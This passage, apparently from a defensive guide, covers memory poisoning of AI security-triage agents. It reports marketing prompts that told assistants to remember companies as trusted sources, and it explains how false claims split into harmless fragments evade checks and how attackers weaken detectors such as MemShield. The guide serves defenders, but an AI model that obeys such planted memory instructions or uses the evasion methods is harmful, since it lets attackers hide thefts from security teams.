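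People already plant memories in AI assistants, mostly for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor, and free software made the buttons easy to add.

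Microsoft reported that the success of these attempts varied by platform and over time, but not how many changed an assistant's memory. The attempts targeted general assistants, so the findings don't show whether anyone has poisoned a security agent in use. A successful case could easily go unnoticed because the agent would close alerts as harmless.

Microsoft recommends searching emails, Teams messages and click records for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". A click followed minutes later by a memory update is much stronger evidence of poisoning than a link in an email, which shows only an attempt. The keywords work because every prompt that Microsoft found contained an instruction to remember something. They would miss a plain statement that svc-backup's transfers are approved.

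### Sampling old closures

A team without a known bad case can look for one by re-investigating a random sample of the agent's automatic closures. If 1% of closures are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Reviewing the 300 cases at 10 minutes each would take 50 hours. If analysts recognise only half of the wrong closures they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%. If only 0.1% of closures are wrong, the chance is 26% even if analysts recognise every wrong closure they see, so finding none in the sample can't rule out a rare theft.

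The ranked list makes sampling more efficient. Suppose 100 of 10,000 automatic closures are wrong, and all 100 are among the 1,000 that relied on an entry trusting an outside address. A random sample of 30 from those 1,000 has about a 96% chance of containing a wrong closure and takes five hours to review. The team should still take a smaller sample from the rest, in case the poison is somewhere it didn't expect, and another from the suppressed alerts.

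Analysts should do these reviews blind, without seeing the agent's verdict or its memory.

### Removing an entry and rerunning the case

Once the team has a wrong closure, it can test which entry caused it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe software that removes one retrieved entry at a time and reruns the case. Each entry gets an influence score:

influence = harm in the original result − harm in the result without the entry

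Harm is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent dismisses the svc-backup alert when the false entry is in memory but escalates it when the entry is absent, the entry's influence is 1.

MemAudit also compares entries with others on similar subjects. A separate model judges whether they contradict each other, and entries with many contradictions get a high anomaly score. MemAudit then combines the influence and anomaly scores, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and removes the entries that rank highest.

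Tan and colleagues tested this on an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants false records through normal requests. In one task, the word "food" in a question made the agent give wrong answers. In the other, a shopping agent bought the attacker's product when asked for a toothbrush. Poisoned records made up 15% to 20% of memory.

Before the audit, the attack succeeded in 50% to 83% of cases, depending on the task and model. After it, the attack never succeeded in five of the six combinations of task and model, and succeeded in 10% of cases in the sixth. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference. Auditing by influence alone left a success rate of 28% to 48%, and auditing by anomaly alone left 32% to 50%.

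These results depend heavily on the 0.6 weight. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still succeeded in 19% to 40% of cases. A team wouldn't know the best weight for its own memory in advance, so it shouldn't expect near-perfect results.

MemAudit also stopped working when poisoned entries made up about a quarter of memory. In the shopping task, the attack then succeeded at least 80% of the time even after the audit. The poisoned entries supported each other, so removing one changed little, and they no longer looked unusual. In a security agent, the audit may fail in the same way with much less poison. Three false entries among 600 are 0.5% of the store, but they could be all that the agent retrieves about svc-backup and the outside address.

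Rerunning a triage case is also harder than repeating a question, because lookup results can change. A reputation service that had no record of the address in September may list it as hostile today, and the agent would then escalate with or without the false entry. The team should therefore supply the saved results of the original lookups and limit new searches to data available at the time. It should also run the case several times with the entry and several times without it.

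Testing five entries in each of 40 cases, with five repeats, takes 1,000 runs. At the 23,600 tokens per alert reported for *CORTEX*, those runs would use 23.6 million tokens.

### Poison split into harmless fragments

Reading each entry takes less work than rerunning cases, but it catches only poisoned entries that look wrong on their own. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this with a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases. The benchmark is called MemPoison, as is an unrelated attack by Wang and colleagues that exploits names. Some cases contain a single false record. Others split the falsehood across several plausible records, or use a record that has no effect until a certain situation arises.

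An attacker could split the claim about svc-backup into three entries:

- "The company keeps off-site copies with a contractor."
- "The contractor receives its copies at night."
- "The contractor's server is at this address."

The first two may be true, and none of the three mentions svc-backup or asks the agent to ignore anything. But an agent that retrieves all three while investigating a night-time transfer to the address has a harmless explanation for the transfer.

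Gao and colleagues tested ten models and a range of defences. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| A language model judges each record before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
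| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

These defences mostly act before an entry reaches memory, but a reviewer who later reads the entries one by one faces the same problem. In *MemMorph* (2026), a language model that looked for suspicious entries reduced an attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the tasks. The attack's poisoned records read like ordinary experience.

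Gao and colleagues also measured what happens when software removes the poison and reruns the case. Removing a single false record restored the correct answer in 95.7% of cases where the agent had given the attacker's answer. Removing all the fragments of a split attack did so in 88.9%. To measure how two entries work together, they use this formula:

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

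In the simplest case, the effect is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't:

| How the entries work | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The average interaction in the split attacks was positive, at 0.18, which is consistent with fragments that work only in combination. Rerunning the case with one fragment removed can therefore expose that fragment even if it looks harmless to a reader. This method fails when the attacker plants several copies of the same claim, because the remaining copies keep the verdict unchanged.

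Testing every pair among ten entries would take 45 versions of the case. The team can use fewer versions by first removing all ten entries. If the verdict changes, the team puts them back one at a time, beginning with the best supported, and leaves out any entry that brings back the benign verdict. This takes 11 versions and finds every copy of a poisoned claim. If the claim is split across several entries, the method finds the fragment that completes the explanation, and the team then has to look for the others by their source.

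The team can't find poison that hasn't yet had an effect by reviewing old cases. In Gao and colleagues' tests with defences in place, 39% of the split attacks got their fragments into memory, but the agent never retrieved all the fragments together. The team can look for such poison by running the agent on copies of known attacks that involve the accounts and addresses named in suspicious entries.

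### Finding groups by their metadata

Fragments and copies often share an origin even when their wording differs. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, use this to detect coordinated poisoning. Their software ignores what the entries say and calculates three numbers for each group of entries that a memory search returns:

- the share of pairs written within a set time of each other
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
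- the share of entries with the most common context label, such as the same session

Suppose a search about svc-backup returns four entries. Three came from one outside address in one session, within a few seconds of each other, and the fourth came from a change record last year. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, which gives 0.50. The four entries have two writers, which also gives 0.50, and three share a session, which gives 0.75. In the researchers' example with these values, the combined score was 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the software flagged the group.

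If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges the entries one by one. Across 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, the full system caught 99% of poisoned groups, compared with 38% for the language model alone. The full system wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean groups.

Attackers who know the method can weaken it. The detection rate fell to 73% when they used different writers, to 87% when they spread the entries out in time, and to 47% when they disguised all three features. The method isn't designed to catch a single false entry. The tests also used general questions and programming tasks. Honest entries may cluster more in a SOC, because a busy analyst can write 20 true lessons in an afternoon.

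MemShield is meant to run whenever an agent reads its memory, but a team can apply the same calculations to saved retrieval logs. Used this way, it is better suited to triage, because flagging 9.6% of 20,000 cases a day would produce 1,920 warnings. The writer recorded for each entry has to be its original source. If the software records the agent as the writer of every entry, every group of four gets the same high value of 0.75 for shared writers.

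### What tool-call sequences can reveal

Defenders can also look for poisoning in the order of an agent's actions. An agent that sends data to an attacker because of a false memory has to read the memory first, so the log should contain a retrieval followed by a transfer. Leong found this sequence in all 289 successful attacks in the main tests where the agent could get the attacker's information only through a logged memory search.

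The sequence also appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of sessions on harmless tasks across 13 models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4 in 100 flagged sessions would be real attacks. Checking for outside recipients didn't solve this, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in the test. Leong had earlier recommended the sequence as a first filter but has withdrawn that advice. In another test, where software inserted the memory automatically, none of the 141 successful attacks produced the sequence.

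A triage agent with memory routinely reads a memory and then closes an alert, so finding that sequence in the log can't identify a poisoned entry. The log is still valuable for repair, because once the team knows an entry is false, they can look up which cases retrieved it.

### Repairing the memory and the verdicts

The team should first move the suspicious entry to a quarantine that the agent can't read. This keeps the evidence and lets the team restore the entry if it turns out to be true.

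Provenance is the best guide to what else to remove. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested seven clean-up procedures on a memory with 30 poisoned entries. Each procedure's score is the harmonic mean of the share of poisoned entries removed and the share of useful entries kept, multiplied by a measure of how well the poison stays out of the memory. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero.

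In Munirathinam's benchmark, removing everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. The test is small, and Munirathinam also developed the memory software, but the gap is large. Munirathinam's recovery tool can also preview each deletion and restore deleted entries, which helps when a team isn't sure how much a clean-up will remove.

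None of the automatic procedures except deleting everything could handle a false instruction inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source, such as "svc-backup copies files to backup01 and to the contractor's address each night". Deleting the entry also loses the true half, so a person should rewrite it from the original evidence.

Asking the agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. Chen, Xie and colleagues gave agents a neutral clean-up request that didn't identify the false content. The agents removed or neutralised the poison and kept every required true memory in only 56.1% of the cases where poisoning had succeeded. The researchers judged this from the memory, not the agents' reports.

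The team should next trace everything derived from the false entry. It should follow the recorded links and also search every store for the account and the address, since a summary may have lost its links. In the svc-backup case, this should lead to the rule about service accounts, which the team can rebuild from the 27 genuine closures on svc-dbcopy. The team should also correct the three false closures, or an agent that reads past cases will learn the same lesson again. Any model trained on those closures needs retraining from a clean version.

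Tan and colleagues suggest rolling the memory back if the poison has spread too widely to trace. The security team restores a copy from before the first false entry, then adds back later entries whose evidence it can confirm.

Repairing the memory doesn't change the agent's past verdicts, so the team has to re-triage the affected alerts. The false entry and the general rule affected up to 1,230 alerts in 90 days, and reviewing them all at 10 minutes each would take analysts up to 205 hours. The agent can go through them first with the repaired memory. Analysts then read every case whose verdict changes, every transfer to an outside address and a random sample of the rest. Exclusions prevented alerts from being created, so the team has to run the original detection rule over stored telemetry to find what was missed. A confirmed theft becomes a new incident, and its dates may help the team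 find more entries to check.

Finally, the team should confirm that the false claim doesn't return to memory. The old web request is still in the logs, and an automated process could read it again. Before turning memory writes back on, the team can feed that request and the original cases to a copy of the agent, let consolidation run, and search the stores for the claim. It should then test the copy with a new transfer by svc-backup to the attacker's address and a normal copy to backup01. The agent should escalate the first and still treat the second as routine. Repeating the test after a week and a month would catch a claim that returns through a scheduled import or a slower consolidation job.

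## Telling deliberate poisoning from ordinary labelling error

Removing the false entry about svc-backup doesn't explain how it got into memory. If analysts made a mistake, the remedy is training and clearer closure categories. If someone planted the entry, the company may have an intruder or a dishonest employee, and it needs an incident response to contain the accounts involved and find out what else the attacker reached.

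The team can repair the memory before it knows whether the error was deliberate, because a false entry does the same harm either way. But it should first save the sign-in logs and the edit history of the cases, which may expire before anyone asks for them.

A memory entry can be poisoned without any analyst acting in bad faith. In the svc-backup example, the honest analysts' closures were labelling errors even though the entry was poisoned. The team therefore has to ask separately whether anyone planted the false belief and whether the person who closed the case was involved.

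### How often honest analysts and agents are wrong

An error rate looks suspicious only when compared with the normal rate. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) measured the normal rate for ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC, who judged whether alerts were worth escalating. The first five analysts recruited followed a set process for gathering evidence, and the next five worked in their own way. A more senior analyst labelled 50 of the alerts blind, which gave 200 junior judgements to check against those labels.

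| | Wrong on alerts worth escalating | Wrong on other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a set process | 15 of 44 (34%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |
| With a set process | 5 of 44 (11%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |

The researchers didn't assign analysts to the two groups at random, so the process may not explain the whole difference. In both groups, though, analysts were more likely to dismiss an important alert than to escalate an unimportant one.

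In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC and 30 minutes to judge them. Of 72 decisions, 60 were right, nine were wrong and three were missing. Two analysts made five of the nine mistakes.

Agents make many mistakes too, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. ALERT-BENCH, a test published in October 2026 in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replays recorded telemetry through a working SIEM. An agent receives one alert and must search for the evidence itself. The main comparison used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a four-day attack. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common methods organised their reasoning.

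All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, whereas independent errors at their miss rates would have produced only about nine shared misses. Twenty of the 26 came from scans of one website for weaknesses in WordPress, its publishing software. Two had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, so no agent could have told them apart from the log line alone.

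GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The agent's design also makes a large difference. With the same model, the paper's own design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, although it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. A team therefore has to measure its own error rate, rather than rely on a published one, by having analysts re-examine a random sample of closures blind. If 10 of 200 are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. The team should calculate separate rates for different types of alert, because an average hides the higher error rates on harder types.

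### Disagreements that look like errors

Some apparent errors come from vague closure categories. Suppose a rule detects a port scan, and the scan turns out to be the company's own weekly check. One analyst closes the alert as a false positive because there was no attack. Another closes it as benign because the rule correctly detected a scan. They agree about what happened, but their closure codes differ. At the US supercomputing centre described earlier, such benign triggers made up 49% of alerts, so two analysts with different habits could appear to disagree about nearly half of the alerts.

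Researchers haven't settled the definition either. Moosmann and colleagues point out that some studies count benign triggers as false positives and others don't. In their own study, the summary of cases lists a set of Windows connectivity checks as a false positive, but a footnote describes them as a true alarm because that machine should never have made them.

People can label the same data differently even when they share a definition. In *Moving Metric Detection and Alerting System at eBay* (2020), people labelled unusual points in business data using the same written definition of an alert. For more than half of the points that anyone labelled as an alert, at most half of the people who saw the data agreed. The company's specialists later explained that some of them wanted an alert only after three abnormal days in a row, because many faults repair themselves. These were not security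 alerts, but analysts in a SOC can also differ over what deserves attention.

The university SOC shows how few disagreements may be clear mistakes. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's draft verdict with the analyst's final verdict on 108 tickets. The two differed on 36, but in 29 of those at least one side was uncertain. In the other seven, the agent called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Only one was a clear error by the agent, which had mistaken a reference in the alert for malware found on the computer. The other six could reasonably have gone either way. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation against a detection rule for malicious traffic. In four of those five, the traffic had already been blocked, so "malicious" could describe the attempt and "benign" the result. The analysts had seen the agent's draft before they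 decided, so independent judgements might have differed more often.

Chen and colleagues attribute inconsistent labels to differences in analysts' standards, since two analysts can have good reasons to treat the same alert differently. That is sensible for ordinary disagreement, but their method assumes that nobody has manipulated the labels, so it can't rule out poisoning.

A label can also be unverified without being wrong. In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) studied copies of computers' working memory that a public dataset labelled benign. Simple detection rules flagged all of these copies in two sets (15 of 15 and 18 of 18). The researchers don't conclude that the computers were infected, because legitimate security software and faults in the copying also trigger the rules. They recommend recording whether other evidence contradicts a label, what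 that evidence is, and whether the item is fit for training. A SOC that added the same fields to its closures could keep a doubtful closure away from the agent without declaring it false or blaming whoever made it.

### Signs of poisoning and their innocent explanations

Honest labelling errors tend to be more common when alerts are difficult or workloads are heavy, and they often reflect an analyst's habits. Poisoned labels tend to benefit one party, appear shortly before related activity, and cluster around one account or source. But each of these signs can have an innocent cause.

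| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| All the errors help one attacker | Honest mistakes also lean towards dismissal | Look for similar errors that helped nobody |
| New activity follows the closures | The account often does new things | Count how often it did so before |
| One analyst made most of the errors | Habit, or harder cases | Give colleagues the same alerts |
| Several analysts made the same error | They relied on the same note or AI explanation | Trace the evidence behind each closure |
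| Alerts of one type suddenly become benign | The company installed new software | Check installation records |

In ALERT-BENCH, every missed attack alert helped the same attacker, because the recording contained only one attack. Errors that all help one attacker are therefore weak evidence of deliberate poisoning by themselves. The evidence is stronger if the same analysts mislabel that attacker's alerts but label similar alerts correctly.

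Timing also needs to be compared with the account's usual behaviour. Suppose svc-backup sends data to a new address two days after a false closure. If the account previously contacted a new address on 10% of days, there was a 19% chance of seeing one within two days anyway (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). If it had contacted no new addresses in a year, the timing is much more suspicious.

When several analysts make the same error, they may have trusted the same source. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), based on a survey of 248 SOC professionals and 24 interviews, found that staff would accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. An agent that repeatedly gives a convincing but wrong explanation could lead analysts to wrongly close a series of alerts in good faith. The team still has to find out where the agent got the explanation, because an attacker may have planted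 it.

A sudden change in what counts as benign can also happen without poisoning. Chen and colleagues compared alerts about stolen credentials from two periods. Nearly all the alerts came from the same detection rule. In the later period, 87.7% of the benign alerts came from programs that hadn't appeared in the earlier one, such as new security software and applications that employees had started using.

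### Eight wrong closures out of ten

Suppose 5% of a SOC's closures are wrong, and reviewers find that eight of the last ten closures about svc-backup were wrong. If each closure had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability of eight or more errors would be:

45 × 0.05⁸ × 0.95² + 10 × 0.05⁹ × 0.95 + 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000016

If errors are independent, the probability of eight in ten closures being wrong is about 1.6 in a billion, so unrelated slips are not a credible explanation. That figure is not the probability that the analysts are innocent. Closures about the same account are rarely independent, because analysts can repeat one misunderstanding every night. If there is a 2% chance of such a misunderstanding about a given account, eight errors in ten are roughly 12 million times as likely as they would be if errors were independent. The calculation shows that the errors probably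 have a common cause, but not whether that cause was malicious.

The 5% may also be the wrong rate for these alerts. In the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, one analyst without a set process misjudged five of the eight alerts that deserved escalation. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of five or more mistakes in eight would be about 1 in 65,000, so the errors would look deliberate. At 34%, the rate for all analysts without the process on such alerts, the chance is about 1 in 10, so it is not surprising that one of the five analysts in the group did this badly.

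Smaller clusters appear by chance when a team checks many accounts. If errors are independent and occur at a 5% rate, an account with ten closures has a 1.15% chance of three or more errors. Among 500 such accounts, about six would reach that number.

### How other evidence changes the odds

Once the team has ruled out chance, the useful comparison is between poisoning and an honest misunderstanding. It starts with the prior odds, which are how common poisoning is relative to honest misunderstanding in similar clusters, judged before the team looks at the details of this one. There seems to be no published figure for how often false closures are deliberate, so the team has to estimate it from its own past cases and try several values.

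Suppose 2 in 100 such clusters are poisoning, which makes the odds 2 to 98. For each new piece of evidence, the team estimates how many times more likely it would be after poisoning than after an honest misunderstanding, and multiplies the odds by that number. The multipliers below are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Chance of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | 2% |
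| Eight of ten closures are wrong | 1 | 2% |
| Nobody can vouch for the outside address | 10 | 17% |
| The analyst's account signed in from an unfamiliar computer just before the closures | 20 | 80% |

The eight errors don't change the odds of deliberate poisoning, because an honest misunderstanding is just as likely to produce them. Evidence that distinguishes the two has to come from outside the closures.

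The multipliers are valid only if each piece of evidence adds information that the others don't. An unfamiliar computer, an unusual location and a sign-in at 3 a.m. may all result from one business trip, so multiplying by 20 for each would greatly overstate the chance of poisoning. If travel records explain the sign-in, its multiplier falls to about 1 and the chance of poisoning returns to 17%.

The final figure is the chance that anyone poisoned the agent, whether the analyst or someone else. An unfamiliar computer raises that chance, but it also suggests that someone else was using the analyst's account.

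### What label-noise methods can find

Software can search thousands of closures for probable mistakes. A common method, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data and has it estimate the chance of each label for the cases it hasn't seen. It repeats this until every case has an estimate. For each label, it then calculates a threshold:

threshold for "malicious" = average estimated chance of "malicious" among cases labelled malicious

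If this average is 70% and the model gives a case labelled benign a 90% chance of being malicious, the method flags the label as a likely error. It also counts such cases to estimate how often analysts label malicious alerts as benign.

This works well for isolated slips but badly for consistent poisoning. If analysts labelled 38 of 40 similar thefts malicious and two benign, the model learns from the 38 and flags the two. But suppose there are 30 false benign closures on svc-backup's transfers to the attacker's address, and the software holds out a fifth of the data at a time. When it checks six of them, about 24 others are in the training data, so the model learns that these transfers are benign and does not flag the six.

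Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category, so that every malicious alert is equally likely to be labelled benign. Neither poisoning nor honest error fits this assumption, because attackers target particular alerts and analysts make more mistakes on hard ones. Chudasama and colleagues add that such methods presuppose a correct label that some random process has changed, whereas the right label for some activity is unclear.

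Holding out related cases together improves the search. If the software removes every closure that involves the attacker's address, the model has to classify those transfers using cases from other accounts and destinations. If the data includes known thefts, the model may then flag the transfers as similar.

Comparing several models only partly solves the problem, because models trained on the same false labels can make the same mistake. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes a triage system that uses disagreements between two models to decide which alerts people should review. According to the paper, no check of this kind can detect errors the models share, so the system adds a separate risk score to catch some of them.

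A careful attacker can also keep false closures within the normal variation in errors. In 1,000 closures with a 5% error rate, about 50 are wrong, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about seven. An attacker who adds three false closures on difficult alerts, through different accounts, doesn't visibly change the total. A list of likely label errors is a good place to start a review, but entries that aren't on it may still be false, and being listed is not evidence that an error was deliberate.

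### A procedure for judging intent

The team should test innocent explanations before asking anyone to defend themselves. If an attacker may control the analyst's account, the team should lock it immediately and investigate afterwards.

1. **Relabel the cases blind.** Mix the ten suspect cases with 30 ordinary ones from the same rule. Give them to at least two analysts who haven't seen them, without the original closures, the names of the people who made them or the reason for the review. Then have other analysts judge copies from which the team has removed all text that an outsider could have written.
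2. **Check the session and the account.** Find out where the sign-in came from, whether the person opened the evidence, and how long they spent on the case. Run the same checks on a few colleagues from the same shift, because ordinary sessions contain oddities too.
3. **Search for who gained.** List what the false closures allowed to continue, who controlled it, and whether that person could have influenced the evidence or the closures. Include outsiders, other employees and anyone with access to the analyst's account.
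4. **Interview the analyst without accusation.** Explain that the evidence may have been designed to deceive, and ask what made the activity look routine. If the account may be compromised, arrange the conversation by phone or in person.
5. **Record one of three conclusions:** error, poisoning or undetermined. List the innocent explanations that the team tested and what it found.

Comparing the two versions of the relabelling test helps separate explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. If analysts call the transfers benign only when they can see the claim about an approved contract, the claim is deceiving them and probably deceived the original analyst. If they make the same mistakes without seeing it, the alerts are hard to label or the procedure is unclear. If they get nearly everything right in both versions, the session check matters more, though the original analyst may still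 have been tired or had less information.

A normal-looking session doesn't rule out deliberate poisoning, since an insider uses their own computer and malware on an analyst's computer can act in the analyst's name. Closing many cases within seconds doesn't prove that an analyst mislabelled them on purpose. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who skim alerts by severity or rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign.

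The team should give little weight to a poor explanation in the interview. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, honest analysts failed to properly explain 38 of their 60 correct decisions (63%). Even if every dishonest analyst explained poorly, a poor explanation would multiply the odds of dishonesty by only about 1.6 (1/0.63). Neither confidence nor experience reliably went with good explanations in that study, so a hesitant answer is weak evidence too.

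Starting an incident response requires much less certainty than accusing a person. Suppose a response takes 40 hours, and an overlooked intruder would do damage equivalent to 2,000 hours of work. If the response would reliably find the intruder, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of poisoning exceeds 2% (40/2,000). At 17%, the team should investigate the address and the accounts, but that probability is far too low to justify disciplining anyone.

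The procedure must treat the analyst fairly, partly because unfair treatment makes the SOC less safe. Analysts who expect an accusation will hide their mistakes, and the agent will keep learning from those mistakes. The team should tell the analyst what it is examining as soon as that no longer endangers the investigation, show them the evidence and give them a chance to respond. Someone other than the analyst's direct manager should decide on any personal consequences under the company's normal employment rules, and an undetermined case should have no consequences for the analyst.

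Raw error counts are an unfair basis for choosing whom to investigate. At the error rates of the analysts without a set process, someone would make about 14 mistakes per 100 alerts if 30% of the alerts in their queue were worth escalating, and about seven if 5% were. Two analysts with these queues would be equally skilled, and the one with more errors may have the harder queue because the team trusts them with it.
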